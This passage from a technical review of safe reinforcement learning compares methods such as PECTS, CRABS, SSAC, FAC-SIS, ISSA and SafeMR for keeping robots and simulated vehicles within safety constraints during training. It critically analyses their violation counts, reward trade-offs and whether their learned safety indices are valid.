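PECTS simulates every action sequence several times, choosing an ensemble member at random for each step. If any run breaks the condition, it replaces the actions up to that point with the start of a safe sequence. If no safe sequence remains, it restarts the search. After five failures it enters a recovery mode, which ignores reward and searches for the actions with the largest safety margin.

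### The exit probability and model error

The theory behind PECTS gives an upper bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. The bound is low if h starts high, the noise is small, the number of steps is small and h rarely falls far below its expected value in one step. The condition allows h to shrink by 5% per step, so only 28% of its starting value counts after 25 steps and 8% after 50.

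An existing theorem uses the largest possible surprise fall in h. PECTS keeps h between −1 and 1, so it can guarantee only that the fall is at most 2. In a test with a simulated car, the resulting limit stayed close to 1, which rules out almost nothing. Kaypak and colleagues derived a tighter limit for Gaussian noise, under which large falls are very unlikely. The tighter limit was close to zero for 25 steps, or half a second, but rose near walls for 40 and 50 steps. They calculated both limits from the true distribution of the noise, which a robot would have to estimate.

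These limits apply only if the certified region contains no unsafe states and the barrier condition holds for the real robot. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the condition still holds despite model error if each chosen action has enough slack. With L = 1, if the predicted mean is wrong by up to 0.02 and the predicted spread is too low by up to 0.01, the required slack is 0.03. But the planner accepts actions even with no slack. Training encourages a margin at visited states, but the method does not ensure that it is large enough.

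Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS on three simulated robots: a unicycle, a car and a point robot that controls its acceleration. Each robot had two tasks, following a circle between walls and reaching a goal among obstacles. They trained five policies per task and ran each for 200 episodes. The table compares PECTS with PPO-Lag, a model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier, and with a planner that combines the same kind of ensemble with a learned safety classifier. The figures in brackets are the share of episodes without a violation.

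| Task | PECTS | Planner with classifier | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle (reward) | 1195 (100%) | 1275 (100%) | 1234 (97.9%) |
| Car, circle (reward) | 1154 (100%) | 1239 (89.5%) | 1262 (94%) |
| Point robot, circle (reward) | 1107 (100%) | 1149 (100%) | 1270 (100%) |
| Unicycle, goals reached | 99.9% (100%) | 90.8% (100%) | 89.8% (94.5%) |
| Car, goals reached | 98.0% (100%) | 77.4% (100%) | 3.4% (84.8%) |
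| Point robot, goals reached | 100% (100%) | 99.5% (100%) | 99.3% (86.4%) |

PECTS was the only method with no violations in any of the six tasks, and it trained for 500 episodes, compared with 5,000 for PPO-Lag. But it was safer than the simpler planner in only one task. Even if all 1,000 episodes per task were independent, seeing no violations would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.3%. The results also cover only finished policies. Early in training, the planner often found no safe sequence and had to use its recovery mode, and Kaypak and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred then.

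### The price of certifying first

CRABS had no violations in its four tasks, but the count began only after it had a safe starting policy. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by running ordinary soft actor-critic for up to 100,000 steps and taking the first version that proved safe. During this training, each violation brought a reward of −30 and ended the episode, but violations could still occur. For two of the tasks, they also trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe trajectories, collected by adding noise to the starting policy. On a physical machine, the starting policy would have to come from an engineer, a simulator or existing data.

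The starting policy also limits what the agent can discover. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) likewise executes only policies that are safe under every plausible model, and its set of safe policies grows as data arrive. But the full set of safe policies may have separate parts, and an agent that never takes a risk cannot cross between them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that safe model-based methods generally need a rough model and a backup controller at the start, and that their guarantees hold only with high probability.

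PECTS needs no safe starting policy, but its sensor can require a lot of prior knowledge. For the point robot, which cannot change its speed instantly, the sensor enlarges the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its approach speed. Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed, so the designer has in effect built the robot's braking behavior into the sensor. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that these sensors become complicated for such robots.

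All four CRABS tasks used a pendulum or a cart with a pole and had two to four state dimensions. The hardest took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, including 33 hours for learning certificates. An even grid of 10,000 candidates would have 100 points per dimension in two dimensions, ten in four and about two in twelve. Candidates that move towards failures work better than an even grid, but they can still miss a small region far from all of them. Luo and Ma found that the model was the greater obstacle, because learning an accurate one takes far more data in high dimensions.

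*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) calculates the loss over whole sets of states, which avoids the risk of missing a counterexample. A loss of zero then proves that the certificate is valid. With a learned model, the proof would apply to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) handles larger tasks by relaxing the safety requirement. Its method, SOOPER, limits the expected total cost of an episode and keeps the safe starting policy as a backup. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the backup took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the backup takes over immediately. The paper proves that every training episode stays within the limit with high probability,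 provided that the model's error estimates are sound and the backup is safe. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout training.

SOOPER cannot enforce a strict rule at every state by setting the budget to zero. The estimated cost is never negative, so the sum would always reach the budget and the backup would choose every action. Wendl and colleagues leave safety constraints on particular states to future work.

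## How often safety is violated during training, and at what cost in reward

The papers on SSAC, FAC-SIS, ISSA and CRABS all report zero violations, but SSAC and FAC-SIS aim for this only in the final policy and accept some violations during training. ISSA and CRABS aim for no violations at any point in training. Some of the experiments also count breaches of the decrease condition, whether or not anything dangerous follows.

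A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. In the braking example, a vehicle that is 6 m from the obstacle at 5 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² violates the decrease condition, because φ rises from 0 to 0.08. But if it keeps braking at that rate, it stops 2.9 m from the obstacle, well outside the 1 m limit. With η = 0, a vehicle that starts at φ = 0.5 can meet the decrease condition at every step and still stop 0.5 m from the obstacle.

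Safety violations during training matter more when a policy learns on a physical machine, where every crash is real, than when engineers train it in a simulator and copy the finished version to the machine. Crashes in a simulator waste only computing time.

The usual measures can also mislead. Safety Gym's cost rate is the total cost since the start of training divided by the number of steps so far. It tends to zero once violations stop, however many there were. An agent with 1,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards has a cost rate of 1% after those steps and 0.01% after 10 million. A cost rate that converges to zero is therefore evidence about the final policy, but only weak evidence about how safe the training was.

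### SSAC in Safety Gym

Ma and colleagues tested SSAC with Safety Gym's Point robot, which drives and turns in a flat arena and must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Their four setups differed in obstacle type and size. Pillars are solid, while hazards are marked areas on the ground that the robot can drive across, though doing so incurs a cost.

They trained each method with five random seeds and compared SSAC with four baselines. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within a limit. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a single multiplier to the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO. These three learned from cost signals, with the limit set to zero. PPO-ISSA instead trained a policy with PPO and corrected its actions with the ISSA filter.

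SSAC's final policies had no violations in any of the four setups, while the three cost-based baselines kept violating the rule at a low rate. SSAC had a few violations early in training before its cost rate converged to zero. Each point on the training curves covers the last 20 episodes for each of the five seeds. Even if those 100 episodes were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3%. SSAC's curves stay at zero as training continues, which is stronger evidence than any single point.

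SSAC earned less reward than the unsafe baselines. Ma and colleagues explain that some of these baselines drove straight across the hazards. This route is shorter than any the safety constraint allows, so their reward overstates what a safe policy could achieve.

The comparison with PPO-ISSA is more informative because SSAC and PPO-ISSA are both designed to avoid every obstacle. They ended with nearly the same reward, but PPO-ISSA learned more slowly. Ma and colleagues suggest that SSAC learned faster because its early violations gave it examples of high-reward behaviour. Another possible explanation is that SSAC extends soft actor-critic, which reuses old transitions from its replay buffer, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates and usually needs more of it. Running the ISSA filter on top of soft actor-critic would distinguish between these explanations.

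### SSAC in traffic

The second test of SSAC used SUMO, a traffic simulator, to model a real road intersection with random traffic. The car had to follow a reference path without hitting other vehicles. Two circles represented each vehicle's outline, so each nearby vehicle added four distance constraints. The multiplier network produced a separate multiplier for each constraint. Ma and colleagues could not run PPO-ISSA here because its filter must return the simulator to an earlier state, which SUMO does not support for vehicles.

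All the methods learned to follow the path, and SSAC had no noticeable loss of reward. But a cost rate of about 0.5% remained. If this is a share of steps, it amounts to about one violating step per full 200-step episode. After watching the simulation, Ma and colleagues attributed these violations to SUMO, whose vehicles occasionally drove into the car even after it had stopped. They tried to make the simulated drivers more cautious, without success. Since such collisions were rare, they considered it reasonable that SSAC had not learned to avoid them.

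This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not say what share of the violations had this cause. It also points to a weakness in SSAC, which trains on an average over sampled states. A rare danger therefore has little influence on the policy, whether it comes from a simulator flaw or from a real driver who fails to brake. The remaining 0.5% also conflicts with the paper's abstract, which reports zero violations for the converged policy in all environments, and with a later sentence saying that the cost rate on this task converges to zero.

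Ma and colleagues then ran the trained policy, without further learning, on a real controller for autonomous vehicles. A separate computer simulated the car and the traffic, sent observations to the controller and received its commands. In a left turn with a fast oncoming car, SSAC avoided a collision in two ways. In one run the car braked slightly, steered left and accelerated past the other car. In another it braked harder, moved to the right and waited. With CPO, the car did not slow down, turned too little and collided.

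They also added random errors to the controller's observations. At the highest of the four noise levels, the errors had standard deviations of 0.2 m for other vehicles' positions, 0.2 m/s for their speeds and 5.6° for their headings. The safety index then changed more sharply from step to step, but g, the amount by which an action misses the decrease condition, never rose above zero. "No violation" in this test therefore means that every action met the decrease condition.

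The result is encouraging for sensors whose errors change at random from step to step, because such errors partly cancel out. A sensor that consistently places other cars 0.2 m too far away would be a harder test. The test episodes probably contained no collisions like those seen in training, since being hit by a car that the index tracks would have pushed g above zero.

### FAC-SIS with good and bad indices

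Ma and colleagues tested FAC-SIS in six Safety Gym environments, again with five seeds. The tasks included Goal, where the robot drives to a target, and Push, where it moves a box to the target. The baselines were the same three cost-based methods as in the SSAC experiments, with a cost limit of zero.

They also ran two versions of the algorithm with a fixed index. One used the original safety index φ_0. The other used a handcrafted index that they had chosen from experience:

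φ_h = 0.3 + d_min² − d² − k·ḋ, with k = 1

These versions differed from FAC-SIS only in leaving out the index update, so any difference in the results should come from the index.

| Method | Violations by the final policy |
|---|---|
| FAC-SIS, learned index | None in any environment |
| Fixed handcrafted index φ_h | Some in environments with obstacles of size 0.30 |
| Fixed original index φ_0 | The worst safety results |
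| CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian | Some in every environment |

The theory predicts the poor result for φ_0, because φ_0 ignores speed and so treats many inevitably unsafe states as safe. The failure of φ_h is more surprising, because its safety margin is large. With d_min = 0.30 m, φ_h treats a stationary robot as too close at any distance below 0.62 m, more than twice the required distance. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to states where no available action could make the index fall, a problem that a larger margin does not solve.

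FAC-SIS earned about as much reward as the other methods on the Push tasks. On the Goal tasks, both FAC-SIS and the version with φ_h gave up some reward for safety, and the paper cites earlier work on Safety Gym that found the same trade-off. In the two environments that appear only in the appendix, FAC-SIS earned more reward than the version with φ_h.

The experiments in the six environments show that FAC-SIS can avoid the failures of a poor handcrafted index, but not that learning an index is better than designing one well. SSAC had reached zero violations with an index of the same form as φ_h, also with k = 1 but with a margin of 0.04 instead of 0.3. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ma and colleagues used that index only when they counted breaches of the decrease condition. They left it out of the comparison of safety and reward, so the results do not show whether FAC-SIS would have earned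 more reward than SSAC.

### ISSA with a simulator to query

Zhao and colleagues designed eight Safety Gym environments that varied in task (Goal or Push), obstacle type (hazards or pillars), and obstacle size and number. They trained a policy with PPO and corrected its actions with ISSA throughout training. Their baselines were PPO alone, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, and PPO with the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. They set the cost limit to zero for the two baselines that had one, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

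PPO-ISSA had zero average cost per episode and a zero cost rate in every experiment. A cost rate of exactly zero, unlike one that converges to zero, means that no violation occurred at any step since training began. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO did not achieve this.

Zhao and colleagues report that PPO-ISSA earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods. If the 9% is a standard deviation across tasks, one standard deviation above the mean is 104%, so the filter may not have reduced reward on some tasks. The methods PPO-ISSA was compared with broke the safety rule, so part of the 5% shortfall may be reward that no policy could earn safely.

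The count of zero excludes actions that the filter only tried in the simulator. In the earlier example, with the vehicle 4 m from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s, four of the eight braking rates that ISSA tested would have broken the decrease condition. This doesn't matter in Safety Gym, where the filter can undo each test. But an agent that learned by acting, as SSAC does, would have had to carry out those four actions to learn their effects.

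### CRABS against methods that learn from costs

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks that look simple, but three of them reward the agent for going close to the safety limit.

| Task | State dimensions | Safety limit | Behaviour that earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | Pole within 86° of vertical | Keeping the pole upright |
| Tilt | 2 | Pole within 86° of vertical | Holding the pole near the largest angle at which it can balance |
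| Move | 4 | Pole within 11° of vertical, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart far from the centre |
| Swing | 4 | Pole within 86° of vertical, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Swinging the pole to large angles |

In Tilt, for example, the agent has to lean the pole as far as its motor can hold it, so a small overshoot during exploration can make the pole fall.

The experiments compared CRABS with soft actor-critic, CPO, and two methods that learn to estimate risk from earlier data, Recovery RL and SQRL, running each method four times. Once it had a safe starting policy, CRABS had no violations on any task. The baselines had hundreds of violations before reaching decent rewards, and even on the pendulum they had at least 80 unsafe trajectories.

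Enforcing safety reduced reward on the harder tasks, Move and Swing, where soft actor-critic earned the most. CRABS earned what Luo and Ma call reasonable rewards on all four tasks, and it learned faster than the others at the start of training. They suggest this was because it enforced safety so strictly. A violation ends the episode in these tasks, so an agent that avoids violations collects reward for longer. Recovery RL and SQRL learned faster than soft actor-critic on Move but did poorly on Swing, and CPO did not earn reasonable rewards.

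Soft actor-critic remained unsafe when Luo and Ma raised the penalty for a violation from 30 to 100. It still had around 167 violations, only slightly fewer than before, and its total reward could remain below 2 after a million steps. The agent has to learn where the danger is before a heavier penalty can make it more cautious.

### Why multiplier methods have violations early on

SSAC cannot guarantee that it will avoid violations from the first step, because all the networks it relies on for safety start untrained. The policy acts roughly at random. The critic Q_c, which predicts how far an action will miss the decrease condition, has not yet been trained on any transitions. The multiplier network has not yet been trained to give dangerous states a higher penalty than safe ones.

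The networks must also learn in sequence. First the agent takes an action that breaks the decrease condition, and the critic learns from that transition to predict a positive g. The multiplier at that state starts to rise only after this, because its update is proportional to the critic's prediction. Only the higher multiplier then pushes the policy to brake harder. Suppose the vehicle is 6 m from the obstacle at 5 m/s, an untrained policy never brakes, and the algorithm makes one learning step per action. The vehicle reaches the 1 m limit after ten steps, but the multiplier network first updates at the twelfth.

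Even with a perfect critic, the multiplier would take a long time to become large enough to enforce the constraint. In the worked example of SSAC's updates, braking at rate b reduces the reward by 0.1·b² per step, the step size for the multiplier is 1, and the multiplier has to reach about 9.1 to hold φ at zero. If it starts at zero and the policy adapts fully after each update, it takes about 70 updates before φ rises by less than 0.01 per step. That is more than 800 learning steps, since the multiplier is updated once every twelve. The quadratic penalty that Zhang and colleagues added in 2026 would shorten the delay because it acts before the multiplier changes, but it also depends on an accurate estimate of the violation.

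Starting with high multipliers would not solve the problem. A multiplier scales the critic's prediction, and an untrained critic may wrongly predict that accelerating lowers φ. A high multiplier would then push the policy harder in the wrong direction.

Exploration adds to the risk because SSAC's policy picks actions at random around an average while it is learning. If the average braking rate is only just enough to hold φ at zero, the vehicle will brake too gently about half the time. In FAC-SIS, the index may also be wrong at the start, so the agent can meet the decrease condition and still drive into an inevitably unsafe state.

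### Whether a better start would prevent them

Ma and colleagues acknowledge the early violations as a limitation of SSAC, but say it could avoid violations throughout training if it starts from a suitable feasible policy. For future work, they propose pre-training the critic so that it can predict changes in the safety index before the agent acts in the real world.

This reply is more plausible for SSAC than for a method that learns from costs, because the safety index lets SSAC learn from breaches of the decrease condition that cause no crash. A starting policy that brakes a little too gently could therefore give the critic the data it needs without ever crossing the 1 m limit.

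Pre-training also suits SSAC's one-step critic, which can learn from transitions recorded under any policy, so engineers could collect them with a very cautious controller. But a critic trained only on gentle driving would have to extrapolate to the effect of hard braking, which the vehicle needs in an emergency.

A safe starting policy is not enough by itself, because learning changes it from the first update. If the critic is still untrained, nothing reliably keeps the policy from giving up safety for reward, and it may stop braking before the critic can predict the violations that would follow. The proposal therefore needs both a safe starting policy and a critic that is accurate before that policy begins to change.

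The CRABS experiments offer some evidence on both parts, although they did not include SSAC. Luo and Ma gave soft actor-critic and CPO a safe starting policy, and gave Recovery RL and SQRL 40,000 steps of earlier data. Recovery RL used this data, half from a random policy and half from the safe starting policy, to pre-train its estimate of risk. All four methods still had many violations. None of them used a safety index, so the results show only that a safe start or pre-training is not enough for methods that learn from costs.

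More recent work supports keeping the safe policy available throughout training instead of only starting from it. SOOPER, the 2026 method that Wendl and colleagues tested on a remote-controlled race car, stayed within its cost limit throughout training because its original safe policy could take over at any step. SSAC has no such backup. Adding one would also require a rule for when to switch to it, and SSAC would then contain a kind of safety filter.

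### Which comparisons are like for like

Some of the comparisons isolate the effect of one method, while others change several things at once.

| Comparison | What was the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| FAC-SIS and the fixed indices φ_0 and φ_h | Tasks, learning algorithm, number of seeds | Nothing apart from the index |
| PPO-ISSA and PPO | Tasks, learning algorithm | The filter could query the simulator |
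| SSAC and PPO-ISSA | Tasks, goal of zero violations | Learning algorithm, access to the simulator |
| SSAC or FAC-SIS and the cost-based baselines | Tasks, goal of zero violations | Learning algorithm, use of a safety index |
| CRABS and soft actor-critic or CPO | Tasks, safe starting policy | CRABS began two tasks with a trained dynamics model |
| CRABS and Recovery RL or SQRL | Tasks | Earlier data with uncounted violations for the baselines |

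The comparison between FAC-SIS and the fixed indices is the cleanest and gives good evidence that the choice of index affects safety. The comparison between PPO-ISSA and PPO is nearly as clean and shows what a filter can do when its predictions are exact.

The only direct comparison between training the condition into the policy and filtering its actions is between SSAC and PPO-ISSA. It supports the claim that the two approaches can reach similar rewards, but not that SSAC learns faster because of how it handles safety. The FAC-SIS experiments had no filter among their baselines, so they do not compare the two approaches.

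The cost-based baselines were at a disadvantage in the Safety Gym tests because they had to learn about danger from violations, while SSAC and FAC-SIS could use a formula for it. The comparison is a fair test of whether the formula helps, but a weaker test of the multiplier network, because the baselines had neither the formula nor a separate multiplier for each state. A version of PPO-Lagrangian that used the safety index with a single multiplier would show how much the multiplier network contributes.

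In the CRABS experiments, soft actor-critic and CPO are the fairest baselines because they also started from a safe policy. The comparison with Recovery RL and SQRL is harder to judge. Their earlier data gave them an advantage, but Luo and Ma did not count the violations in it, which would have widened the gap in favour of CRABS. However, the count for CRABS also leaves out any violations in the run that produced its starting policy.

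Figures from different papers cannot be ranked against each other. ISSA's experiments measured the cost of a hazard by how far the robot had entered it, and the cost of a pillar by whether the robot touched it. The CRABS experiments counted unsafe trajectories, each of which ended at its first violation. The tasks also differ greatly in size. ISSA's agent received 60 to 76 sensor readings at each step, while the state in CRABS's tasks consisted of two to four numbers. Luo and Ma did not run CRABS in Safety Gym, and neither group that used Safety Gym ran its methods on the pendulum and cart tasks. The zero for CRABS therefore comes from much smaller problems than the zero for ISSA, but CRABS had to learn its model.

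## Whether the learned index is valid

To compare safety indices, Ma and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a robot driving past a hazard. With the handcrafted index φ_h, the robot never entered the hazard. But in 30 of the runs it reached a state where no action met the decrease condition, so the index was invalid.

Counting violations cannot settle whether the index is valid, because validity concerns every relevant state and the data cover only the states the agent visited. In the braking example with k = 0.5, full braking can stop φ from rising only at speeds up to 2.5 m/s. A policy that approaches obstacles at 2 m/s can meet the decrease condition at every step, and the FAC-SIS loss J(φ) on its data is then zero. The index fails if a new task or a retrained policy brings the vehicle to the boundary at 4 m/s, and collecting more transitions at 2 m/s would not reveal this.

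Breaches of the decrease condition are better evidence about the index than crashes are, but a breach could come from a flaw in either the index or the policy. When the policy meets the condition at a state, the action it took shows that a suitable action exists there.

### How FAC-SIS fared in its validity tests

Ma and colleagues first counted violations of the decrease condition per episode in Safety Gym. They compared the learned index with φ_0, φ_h and φ_F, an index from the analytic design rule behind ISSA. The count fell to nearly zero and stayed there with the learned index and φ_F, but violations continued with φ_0 and φ_h even after the policy had converged. The learned index therefore worked in almost all the states that its own policy visited.

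Next they searched for states where the index fails, using a simpler task in which the robot has to pass a hazard with a radius of 0.5 m. They divided the states and actions into a fine grid, tried every action at every state, and marked a state as infeasible if no action met the condition. They then plotted the infeasible states and the states visited in training by distance and closing speed, for three sets of starting positions. The infeasible states barely overlapped with the visited ones.

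Any overlap would still appear after each state is reduced to two numbers, distance and speed, because identical states have the same distance and speed. But the search found infeasible states, so the index was not valid everywhere. The claim is only that the agent rarely visited those states, and a different policy might visit them often.

The third test used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method that works backwards from the forbidden states. It finds the largest set of states from which some sequence of actions can avoid a violation forever. No valid index can class a state outside this set as safe. Ma and colleagues plotted three slices of the state space, each at a different heading. In these slices, φ_h classed some states outside the set as safe, while the region φ ≤ 0 for the learned index lay entirely inside the set.

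This is good evidence that learning corrected a dangerous error in φ_h, but an invalid index can also pass the test. In the braking example, the index with k = 0.5 is invalid because φ rises even under full braking when the vehicle is moving at 5 m/s. It would still pass, because the vehicle can stop in time from every state with φ ≤ 0.

The final test consisted of the 100 runs. A run counted as a success if the robot stayed out of the hazard and never reached a state where every action violated the decrease condition.

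| Index | k | σ | n | Successful runs | Runs that reached an infeasible state | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, φ_0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Handcrafted, φ_h | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 70% | 30% | 3.528 |
| Initial index, before learning | not given | not given | not given | 85% | 15% | 2.974 |
| Learned by FAC-SIS | 0.7821 | 0.0958 | 1.149 | 99% | 1% | 3.378 |
| Analytic rule, φ_F | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 3.456 |

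The robot entered the hazard in every run with φ_0 and never with the other indices. The improvement from 85% to 99% is too large to be chance, but the learned and analytic indices differ by only one run. Even if the runs were independent, one failure in 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, and no failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the one failure occurred because the test states differed from the training states.

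The learned index's tracking error was about 2% lower than the analytic index's, but no measure of spread is given, so it is unclear whether the difference is reliable. The initial index tracked better than either, so learning worsened tracking somewhat while making the condition easier to meet.

### Why the learned values work better than the handcrafted ones

The formula for the index explains much of this result. When the robot heads straight for the hazard at speed v, it must brake at a rate of at least v·n·d^(n−1)/k to keep φ from rising. The margin σ affects this rate only through d, by changing the distance at which φ reaches zero. The table gives that distance and the braking needed there, for d_min = 0.5 m.

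| Closing speed | Handcrafted φ_h | Analytic φ_F | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.02 m, 1.02 m/s² | 0.89 m, 0.89 m/s² | 0.95 m, 0.73 m/s² |
| 1 m/s | 1.24 m, 2.49 m/s² | 1.14 m, 2.27 m/s² | 1.28 m, 1.52 m/s² |
| 2 m/s | 1.60 m, 6.39 m/s² | 1.51 m, 6.05 m/s² | 1.92 m, 3.24 m/s² |

With n = 2, a larger margin makes the condition harder to meet, because φ reaches zero further away and the required braking grows with distance. This is why φ_h did worse than φ_F, although the two differ only in σ. The learned index has n close to 1, so it starts braking earlier at high speed and needs much weaker brakes. At low speed, it lets the robot come closer than φ_h does.

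The comparison also gives reason to doubt that φ_F is valid. φ_F has a smaller margin than φ_h, so every state with φ_h ≤ 0 also has φ_F ≤ 0. These states include the inevitably unsafe ones that the reachability test found in the region for φ_h, and a valid index cannot class such states as safe. If the robot had the same limits in both tests, φ_F was invalid, and it got a perfect score only because the 100 runs missed the states where it fails.

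### A constant index with zero loss

A low loss also says little about safety unless something ties the index to the obstacle. The following check is not in the FAC-SIS paper, but it uses only the paper's formulas. Set n = 0 and k = 0 in the index:

φ = σ + d_min⁰ − d⁰ − 0·ḋ = σ + 1 − 1 = σ

The index is now the same number in every state. With η = 0, as in the experiments, the amount by which any action misses the decrease condition is

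g = σ − max{σ, 0}

This equals σ when σ is negative and zero otherwise. It is never positive, so J(φ) = 0 whatever the policy does. A vehicle can drive into the obstacle at full speed without violating the condition.

If σ is positive, the region φ ≤ 0 is empty and the index gives no safety guarantee. If σ is zero or negative, the region contains every state, including crashes. The paper's forward-invariance lemma would then imply that some policy can keep the vehicle safe from every state with φ_0 ≤ 0, which is false for inevitably unsafe states. The lemma holds only under the further conditions that Liu and Tomizuka placed on the form of the index, such as a relative degree of one, and a constant does not satisfy them. A positive η would raise the loss for constants above zero but not for constants at or below zero.

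Yang and colleagues give a rule that excludes the remaining constants. Any state that satisfies a designer's substitute constraint must also satisfy the original constraint at the current step. A constant index at or below zero breaks this rule in every state where the vehicle is too close. The usual index also breaks it when the vehicle is too close but backing away.

The combined loss L' makes the problem worse because it also contains the return. With a constant σ ≤ 0, every policy meets the condition, so the best policy is the one with the highest return. Such an index therefore minimises the training objective L' over all parameter values, even though it gives no protection.

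FAC-SIS stopped far from n = 0 and k = 0, probably because of its starting values and small updates. The paper gives no bounds on σ, n or k. Ma and colleagues found that k and σ fell steadily during training. If training began from φ_h, as it did for the reachability comparison, n also fell, from 2 to 1.149.

Lower bounds on σ, k and n would rule out the worst cases. If σ ≥ 0, k > 0 and n > 0, then whenever the vehicle is approaching the obstacle and φ ≤ 0, d^n is at least d_min^n, so the vehicle is at least the minimum distance away. Without the bound on σ, an index can be useless even with n = 1 and k = 1. In the braking example, these values and σ = −6 give φ = −5 − d + v, which is never positive at speeds up to 5 m/s.

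Even when the parameters must be positive, a small loss does not show that the index is valid, because shrinking the whole index also shrinks its violations. For example, suppose σ = 0 and a vehicle is moving at 5 m/s with its brakes fully on. With n = 1 and k = 0.1, φ reaches zero 1.5 m from the obstacle and rises at 4.5 per second. With n = 0.01 and k = 0.001, φ reaches zero at about 1.65 m and rises at only 0.026 per second. Both indices are unsafe because the vehicle needs 3.5 m to stop in time, but the second index's violation is more than 170 times smaller. A floor on n well above zero would prevent this.

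The form of the index and its bounds therefore link a falling index to a safer vehicle. Minimizing the loss then only has to find an index with that form and those bounds that the machine's actuators can satisfy.

### Reducing conservatism with a magnitude penalty

A valid index can also be too cautious to be useful. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, proposed a method called SafeMR, which adds a penalty on the size of the index. It places the margin inside the power:

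φ = (σ + d_min)^n − d^n − k·ḋ

All three parameters must be positive. The loss is the one from FAC-SIS plus a term that grows with the parts of φ that the designer controls:

L' + a·(σ + d_min)^n + b·k

The weights a and b are positive constants. With a lower index, the decrease condition binds later, so the robot has more freedom.

Zheng and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the return has no gradient with respect to the index, which is true only while the policy is fixed. In FAC-SIS, the multipliers at states that meet the condition exactly already move the index towards higher return, and the penalty strengthens this effect.

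The first test of SafeMR used an aircraft that must turn to avoid another. Its index classed a smaller set of states as unsafe than FAC-SIS did, and that set still covered the whole true unsafe set, which was computed numerically. A handcrafted index gave an even smaller set, but it left out some states that were truly unsafe.

The next experiments used four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds each. SafeMR reached zero violations on all four, with a higher return than any other method that did so.

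| Task | SafeMR return | Best other safe method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars, size 0.15, Goal | 10.034 | 9.286 | 8.1% |
| Pillars, size 0.30, Goal | 8.802 | 6.921 | 27.2% |
| Hazards, size 0.15, Push | 1.639 | 1.020 | 60.7% |
| Hazards, size 0.30, Push | 1.203 | 0.871 | 38.1% |

The paper prints 10.2% for the first task, but its own returns give 8.1%.

The penalty does not act on the parameters quite as the paper describes. Zheng and colleagues state that the first term grows with n, which is true only if σ + d_min is greater than 1. In the task for which they list the learned values, d_min was 0.15 and σ about 0.2, so the term shrinks as n grows and the penalty favours a larger n. The learned values fit this reading:

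| Learned parameter | a = 0.35, b = 0.15 | a = 0.45, b = 0.15 | a = 0.35, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.223 |
| k | 0.835 | 0.753 | 0.882 |
| n | 2.084 | 2.194 | 1.984 |

When a was raised, σ fell and n rose. Raising b, the penalty on k, came with a higher k, which the paper does not explain. Each setting has only one set of values, so this could be chance.

A penalty of this kind can also make a valid index slightly invalid. In the earlier braking example with λ_max = 20, the validity part of the loss was 5·(1 − k)² for k below 1. Adding 0.15·k moves the minimum from k = 1 to k = 0.985, where the index fails at speeds above about 4.9 m/s. Zheng and colleagues concede that the convergence proof for FAC-SIS does not carry over, because the penalty keeps acting on the parameters.

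They did, however, check the learned values without sampling, by putting each of the three sets into the analytic design rule from Zhao, He and Liu. All three passed. This check is possible because the index is a formula with three parameters, and it needs only the robot's speed and acceleration limits and the rule's assumptions about how the robot moves.

### Proving validity with sum-of-squares programming

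If engineers know the equations of motion, they can replace sampled tests with a proof. Sum-of-squares programming does this by showing that no counterexample exists. It starts by writing the conditions for a counterexample as inequalities γ_i ≥ 0, where each γ_i is a polynomial. One inequality states that even the best action fails to lower φ fast enough, and the others state that the speed and position are within their limits. The solver then looks for coefficients p_i ≥ 0 that make

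−1 − p_1·γ_1 − p_2·γ_2 − …

equal to a sum of squared polynomials. At a counterexample every γ_i would be zero or more, so this expression would be −1 or less. But a sum of squares is never negative, so no counterexample can exist. The full method also multiplies the γ_i together to give the solver more terms to work with.

The braking example needs only two inequalities. With k = 1.1, full braking changes φ at the rate v − 5.5, so a counterexample must satisfy v − 5.5 ≥ 0 and 5 − v ≥ 0. Choosing p_1 = p_2 = 2 gives

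−1 − 2·(v − 5.5) − 2·(5 − v) = 0

Zero is a sum of squares, so the index is valid at every speed up to 5 m/s. With k = 0.5, the first inequality becomes v − 2.5 ≥ 0. A speed of 3 m/s satisfies both inequalities, so no such coefficients exist.

Yun and colleagues used this method for the four-legged robot that carried packages. Of the three conditions for forward invariance and finite-time convergence, the form of their index ensured two, suitable roots and a relative degree of one. The program had to establish the third, that a suitable action always exists. Their model had five state variables and three controls, and they had to solve eight versions of the problem, one for each combination of extreme control values.

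Finding the first index took 563 seconds. When the payload changed, adapting the existing solution by gradient steps took less than 10 seconds. The weight k rose from 0.611 with no payload to 0.646 at 3.5 kg and 0.679 at 5.9 kg, because the loaded robot responded less strongly to turning commands.

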